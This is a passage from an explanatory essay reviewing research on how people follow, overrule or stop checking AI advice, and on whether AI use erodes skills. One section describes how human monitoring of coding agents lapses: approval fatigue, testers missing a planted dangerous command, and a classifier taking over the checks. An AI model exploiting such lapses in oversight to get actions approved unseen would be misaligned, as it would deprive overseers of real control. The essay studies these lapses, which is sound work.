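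Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it. They lost about ten percentage points by overruling it, so if anything they relied on it too little. He suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, because the contrast between the two groups was weak and the one significant result only just passed the usual threshold. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, but adds that nobody can tell what caused the effect, because the instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI as well as a higher number.

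Another problem with using the experiment to support the model is that the model assumes effort produces the right answer, but recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More effort could not have corrected many of their decisions, because they weren't good enough at guessing mathematical ability from a CV. So although the experiment is decent evidence that people try less hard when they have better AI, it doesn't give employers much reason to choose worse AI. The loss of effort should matter most where the person knows something that the machine doesn't, as a ward nurse may know that a patient looks worse than his readings suggest.

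### Supervising AI agents

Since then, many programmers have become monitors in Bainbridge's sense. They use AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages, and part of their work is deciding how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the setting.

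Experienced users approved more actions unseen, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

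Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and more reassuring than a rise in approvals alone would have been. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Users who no longer see permission requests can't refuse them, so some interruptions may simply replace refusals. Users also interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. None of these figures measures how many errors users missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the rise, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much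 more often".

People also watched less closely where the work was harder. In agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. If complex tasks go wrong more often or do more damage when they fail, weighing the effort of checking against the harm it prevents would justify checking them more, not less. But most of these actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so much of the lighter supervision may have been sensible.

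By the summer, Anthropic doubted whether approving each step protected anyone. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests. That number alone proves little, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A programmer can judge a plan as a whole and may have strong opinions about it, whereas a permission request is one technical command among dozens and arrives while she is thinking about something else.

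In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

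Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict the decline over a session. The 17% is more surprising, because about five in six testers missed the command before they had had much time to get bored. Perhaps they were already in the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. They also had less to lose than most users, since the code was not their own. Anthropic, for its part, had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more careful than these testers to stop most of the dangerous commands. If other checks caught errors only as often as the testers did, finding one error in a system that errs once in 1,000 cases would take about 245 hours instead of 33.

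The automated check, called auto mode, uses a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers refused only six that the classifier would have let through, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total to just under 90%. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026.

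For those users, a classifier now does most of the checking of Claude Code's actions, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails applies to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. By then, the user may not have looked at a command for hours.

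## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

A programmer may miss an AI's mistake by approving a command without reading it, but people who do read a chatbot's reply may still accept a wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know when the AI is wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They also need to know what people would have answered without the AI, because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have given it anyway.

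### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments on cognitive surrender using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle in this test has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

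Participants with AI could open a chat window beside each puzzle and ask ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had given the chatbot hidden instructions that randomly assigned it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Either way, it added a short explanation and sounded confident.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8%. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave report a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, although the unrounded loss is 14.3. The averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, which were nearly half of the total.

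When participants opened the chatbot, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the harm, because the wrong advice matched the intuitive answer, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many who followed the wrong advice would have made the same error alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of harm. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where participants left it closed, then on about 27% of the puzzles where they asked it, wrong advice led them to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right.

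Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without AI, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle that everyone had to do without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles solved 71.3% when it was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the chatbot often, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

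In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But even with the pay and feedback, they still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

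Shaw and Nave then combined the three experiments with a small online sample, 1,372 people in all. Those who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or did well on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to correct it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They asked 295 people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. People with warmer attitudes to AI did worse when they believed the guidance came from AI, but trust in humans made no difference among those who believed it came from humans. Both teams measured people's attitudes without trying to change them, so their results don't prove that trust itself caused the errors.

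### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but people can also suspend judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions so that the AI would fail, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

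| Study | Money at stake? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
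| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Studies 1a and 1b measured only how often people declined to answer. In Study 1a participants could ask the live model, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later studies used recorded replies. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after each answer. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few declined in that study even without AI. They dropped the confidence question from Study 3 and reminded people of the stakes before every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results,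 and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Based on the averages in the table for Study 3, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, while a person with AI would lose about 36 cents, because people with AI answered nearly every question and were usually wrong.

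Money made people more careful. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it was not. The drop in Study 2 was smaller. In all three studies with stakes, people with AI gave more right answers when they could win or lose money. Money's effect on people's willingness to decline was less consistent. It made no significant difference in Study 2, increased willingness with and without AI in Study 3, and increased it significantly only with AI in Study 4. None of the three studies supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken this effect.

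They argue that accepting the advice can't have been a sensible way to delegate, because it was nearly always wrong. Accepting it did turn out badly, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia, and has no idea what colour the turtle in an Italian cartoon is, has little reason to say "I don't know" once a chatbot has given her an answer. With a newer model, she would often have been right to accept it. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the one about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they frequently got the others right.

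Across the three studies that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. If they had used the AI only where they knew nothing, their accuracy would not have fallen, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would have got right. The answer key may exaggerate the drop slightly, because it accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so a vague guess could be marked right while the AI's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong. But vague guesses are unlikely to explain a drop of two-thirds, and people did better when money was at stake, which suggests that some had doubts they could act on when they had a reason to.

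### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors have more knowledge with which to judge an AI's advice than someone guessing about a film, and more reason to care whether it is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

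In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors harmed only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get, and the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

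An earlier study of mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

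Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which expertise gave better protection. An AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even when it was wrong. The studies used different tasks and kinds of AI, so it's hard to say how much a doctor's training usually protects against bad advice.

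In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good medical system is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a specialised AI whose errors occurred naturally. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of those (78%) the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis, a rate very close to Shaw and Nave's 80%. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong with the AI, or about one in 440 readings.

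The other 81 cases are not entirely reassuring. When a pathologist and an AI make the same mistake, the AI's answer looks like a second opinion supporting hers, and she may be less likely to ask a colleague.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation. Shaw and Nave saw some of each. In their second experiment, 315 of the 485 participants used the chatbot at least twice, and the other 170 used it once or never.

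The two findings are compatible, because aversion tends to follow a visible mistake. Chatbot users may notice too few mistakes to become averse, since wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones and users may never learn which they got. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that just knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it, even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had. Seeing errors does not always put people off good advice. When Shaw and Nave told participants after each puzzle whether they were right, participants followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often.

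Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the rejection of correct advice under-reliance. It was common even in experiments best known for showing that people follow wrong advice. On puzzles where Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right, participants in the first experiment still got 29% wrong, though they could have seen the correct answer with one click. Only about 4 of those 29 percentage points came from puzzles where they read the answer and rejected it. The rest came from puzzles where they never asked the chatbot. Not asking was understandable, given how often the chatbot was wrong, but participants lost more right answers by leaving good advice unread than by following bad advice.

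Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians followed wrong AI advice and how often they ignored right advice. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answers and sources of an AI system called CORA and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%). When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (35.7%). The rates were similar, but physicians ignored right advice more often in total because CORA was usually right, which gave them more chances to do so.

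The physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right, they adopted 76.9% of its corrections if they thought a source supported them and 34.0% if they didn't. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when none seemed to. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people can be misled even when they check.

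### Do people and AI make a good team?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If people had accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, they would have outperformed both.

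Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures could change. The earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies, found that people with AI did 0.64 better on the first comparison and 0.23 worse on the second.

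In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One set of experiments included an example of each. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and the AI 73%, while people with the AI were right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

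People who score lower than the AI advising them are usually relying on it too little. In a task like the hotel reviews, someone who always accepted the AI's answer would get the same score as the AI. If she scores lower, she must be rejecting more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost about ten points this way. So people follow too much wrong advice but still, on balance, overrule a better AI too often, because they can't tell right advice from wrong well enough.

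Some teams do better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and those working with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve, perhaps because a conversation can help someone think even when its conclusion is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 2024 data, points out that most of the experiments gave people no feedback on whether they had been right, so they had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were better in the few experiments that gave feedback, though this finding is tentative.

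Results in medicine look more like the average. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with an AI model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who used it gained only a small part of its advantage. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone.

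### When is it rational to follow the AI?

All this supports the objection to the whole idea of cognitive surrender that it is sensible to follow an AI that is usually right, which Shaw and Nave accept is sensible. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the main issue is knowing when AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you.

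Shaw and Nave's own figures show how good an AI has to be before access to it pays. Suppose it is right with probability *p*. Access raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, so the average change is

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* is more than 15/40, or 37.5%. With the unrounded results, the break-even point is nearer 36%. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, which is above the break-even point, so access to it raised accuracy by about 5 points on average.

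How often the AI must be right to be worth having depends on how well people do without it, so 37.5% is not a general threshold. The well-motivated participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment solved 64.2% of the puzzles they had to do alone. With the chatbot, they solved 81.0% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. They gained about 17 points from right advice and lost about 19 from wrong advice, so the AI would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to improve their results overall. These participants resisted wrong advice better than anyone else in the experiments, but they also had more right answers to lose. For the laypeople in the Columbia experiment, who gained about 13 points and lost about 21, the same calculation gives roughly 62%.

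The calculation also assumes that people will treat the advice the same way even as the AI improves. They will probably consult it more and question it less. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI, so access would improve her accuracy whenever the AI was more accurate than she was alone. For the people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the AI would have to be right more than 45.8% of the time.

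Finally, *p* has to be the AI's accuracy on the questions people actually ask, in their own words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) notes that AI models now score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams but may not do as well in real-world settings, where a patient may leave out the symptom that matters. Still, today's best models are right far more than half the time on most everyday questions. Following them is usually the right choice for someone who knows little about the subject and has no better source, so the objection holds in that case.

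### Errors that are rare, costly or shared

An average can be reassuring even when it includes disastrous errors. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and people respond to it as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Over 10,000 questions, its 9,900 right answers would produce 2,475 extra correct decisions, and its 100 wrong answers would spoil 15 decisions that would otherwise have been correct. People would be much better off with the AI if every decision mattered equally. But the extra correct decisions might each save only a few minutes, while one of the 15 spoiled decisions might be that of a woman who stays at home with chest pain because the AI attributed it to indigestion. If a spoiled decision does, on average, more than 165 times as much harm as an extra correct one does good, people would be better off without the AI.

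When a spoiled decision does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the accuracy needed to break even rises from 37.5% to about 86%. At a hundred times it is about 98.4%, and at a thousand times about 99.8%. So a person might sensibly follow an AI's advice on a recipe but ask a pharmacist before acting on the same AI's advice about mixing medicines. She would have to notice which kind of question she was asking, and the AI's answers to both may sound equally sure.

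In Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment, relying too much on AI advice often had bad effects on third parties as well as on the person who took the advice.

Averages for individuals also don't show what happens when many people rely on the same system. Suppose three doctors each get 90% of diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently. If they vote, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, because two of them rarely misdiagnose the same patient. Now suppose all three always follow the same AI, which is right 95% of the time. Each doctor's accuracy rises by five percentage points, so following the AI is a sensible choice for each of them. But they now all make the same mistakes, so voting no longer helps, and patients are worse off because the majority is right only 95% of the time.

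Doctors read the same textbooks, so their mistakes are never fully independent, and few doctors follow an AI every time. But a chatbot with more than a billion users can give the same wrong answer within a day to many people, including the friends and colleagues they would ask to check it.

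## Does using AI weaken the skills needed to judge it?

People can catch a chatbot's mistake only if they know the subject well enough to recognise it. If using AI wears that knowledge away, people will get worse at checking AI as they come to rely on it more. This is usually called deskilling, which covers both losing an ability and never acquiring it because a machine does the work. Discussions of deskilling often mix it with the much less alarming tendency to make less effort when help is available.

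A hotel manager who has an AI model write her letters to French guests puts less effort into each letter. If she is studying French, she may also learn less than she would by writing the letters herself. If she already writes French well, she may lose that ability within two years. But the saved effort doesn't prove that either harm has happened, since she might spend the free time talking to the guests in French.

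Effort, learning and skill loss each take a different kind of study to measure. Researchers can measure effort during the task, for example by timing people or tracking their eyes. To measure learning, they have to test people without the AI, preferably after a delay, and compare them with a randomly chosen group who never had it. To show that people lost a skill, researchers must also know that they had it, so they need to test people without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with a similar group who went without AI during that period.

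Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the largest datasets can't show whether people are gaining or losing skills. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these show only what people did with the AI's help. The experiments that test people without it have about a thousand participants at most, so nobody knows how AI is affecting the skills of a whole population.

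### Thinking less during the task

Some of the most widely quoted evidence is about effort, not skill. In 2025 Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, published a survey of 319 people who used AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But the researchers asked people to describe their thinking and didn't test it, and a worker who says she thought less about a routine email may have had a good reason. Gerlich's survey of 666 people in Britain, from the same year, linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but this kind of comparison can't show which caused which.

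In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not quote correctly from an essay they had just finished. Less brain activity is to be expected when software does much of the writing, so the recordings are not a sign of damage. A final session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT had to write without it, came closest to testing for a lasting effect. Only 18 of the 54 participants returned for it, and only some of those had been in the ChatGPT group.

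### Practice that doesn't teach

Better evidence exists on learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. According to Fan's summary, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had practised with hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI. Practice scores were therefore a bad guide to learning in both chatbot groups.

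A later review makes it harder to draw a simple rule from this experiment. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence on AI in education. They collected 1,686 papers and judged that 52 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added most recently, 201 were randomised trials or used similar methods, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Students generally learned more when AI helped them understand the material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The reviewers found no evidence on whether any gains last beyond the short term.

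*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging trials, in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Students who could use AI while studying did better on a supervised test without it. Their advantage was about a quarter of what the other students gained from the whole study session, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of it may have come from cheating, because the AI group broke the test's rules more often, but most estimates changed little when Contractor and Reyes left out the rule-breakers. Students who had used the AI to explain concepts kept more of their gains than those who had used it to draft text, but students chose how to use it, so the first group may have been keener to begin with.

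Giving students the answer with an explanation can teach them more than giving them hints first. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 college students practised with one of two chatbots. One gave the correct answer and an explanation straight away, while the other offered encouragement and hints before the answer. Students who used the first chatbot later scored higher. The hints in the Turkish experiment drew on guidance from teachers, while Cao's chatbot generated its own. This may explain the difference, since poor hints may only waste students' time.

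These experiments were short, and researchers decided who got AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* instead used records from an American maths platform to see what students did on their own after ChatGPT came out. Students could easily paste word problems into a chatbot, but not problems that depended on a graph. They began to spend less time practising word problems than graph problems, and on supervised tests their results on word problems fell relative to graph problems. A general decline in effort or ability would have affected both kinds, so this is fairly good evidence that students were skipping practice they needed. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that the study is a working paper and doesn't settle how widespread the harm is.

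### Giving up sooner

A few minutes with AI can affect what people do next. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants worked on a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant. The assistant already had the solutions, and participants could get one by typing "answer?". They then lost access to it without warning and had to do three more problems alone. Other participants did all the same problems without AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody earned more for getting one right.

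| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore kept weak participants who would have been excluded from the other group. In the second experiment everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, which removed the problem, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

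The researchers present their results as evidence of deskilling, but fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. In each experiment, wrong answers made up about half of the gap and skipped problems made up the other half. Missed practice could explain the wrong answers, because the people without AI had just worked through similar problems themselves. The skipping looks more like a change in willingness. Liu and colleagues suggest that after seeing an AI finish a problem in seconds, people feel that doing one themselves takes too long. They tested people immediately, so this feeling may fade within hours, though it might persist in someone who uses AI all day.

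In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which makes the comparison more convincing, but again people had chosen how to use the assistant.

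### Programmers who met fewer errors

None of these tasks involved checking an AI's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer in a trial with 52 programmers. Each had to complete two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find faults in it, which are the skills a person needs to supervise AI's code. It left out questions about writing code, partly because Shen and Tamkin expected details such as the exact form of a command to matter less as AI improves.

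The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on the questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that this is because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out their causes, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Programmers who used the assistant therefore got less of the practice that would have taught them to notice when it is wrong.

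How the programmers used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Four handed it the whole job, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find or check for faults in their code. They took longer, at 31 minutes, but scored only 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, which took 22 minutes, and they scored 65%. The groups are far too small for these scores to be reliable. But if the difference in learning is real, the seven learned more by spending only two or three minutes longer than the people who delegated everything.

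The trial lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of December 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to leave people with less understanding, because an agent needs even less input from its user than a chatbot does. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published its own account of the result even though it sells a coding agent. The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

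*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a later experiment with 55 students, found that those who used AI remembered less of their own programs. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Reciting code is not useful in itself, but a programmer who remembers nothing of her program will find it hard to judge whether an AI's change to it is safe.

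### Can experts lose what they already know?

The main evidence that experts lose skills from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years of experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

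In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the two groups were alike, the doctors missed adenomas that they would previously have found in about 39 patients.

But the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The drop remained after an adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but this could not account for differences that nobody recorded. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found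 per patient stayed the same.

Another figure in the study is hard to explain by lost skill alone. When the doctors used the AI in those later months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier unaided rate. Earlier trials found that AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation like the first, and suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered.

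Even if the drop was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build. The researchers think doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be a change in attention, which can recover.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of AI use, over 5,013 colonoscopies, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before to 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before.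 Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been a temporary effect of switching between working with and without AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

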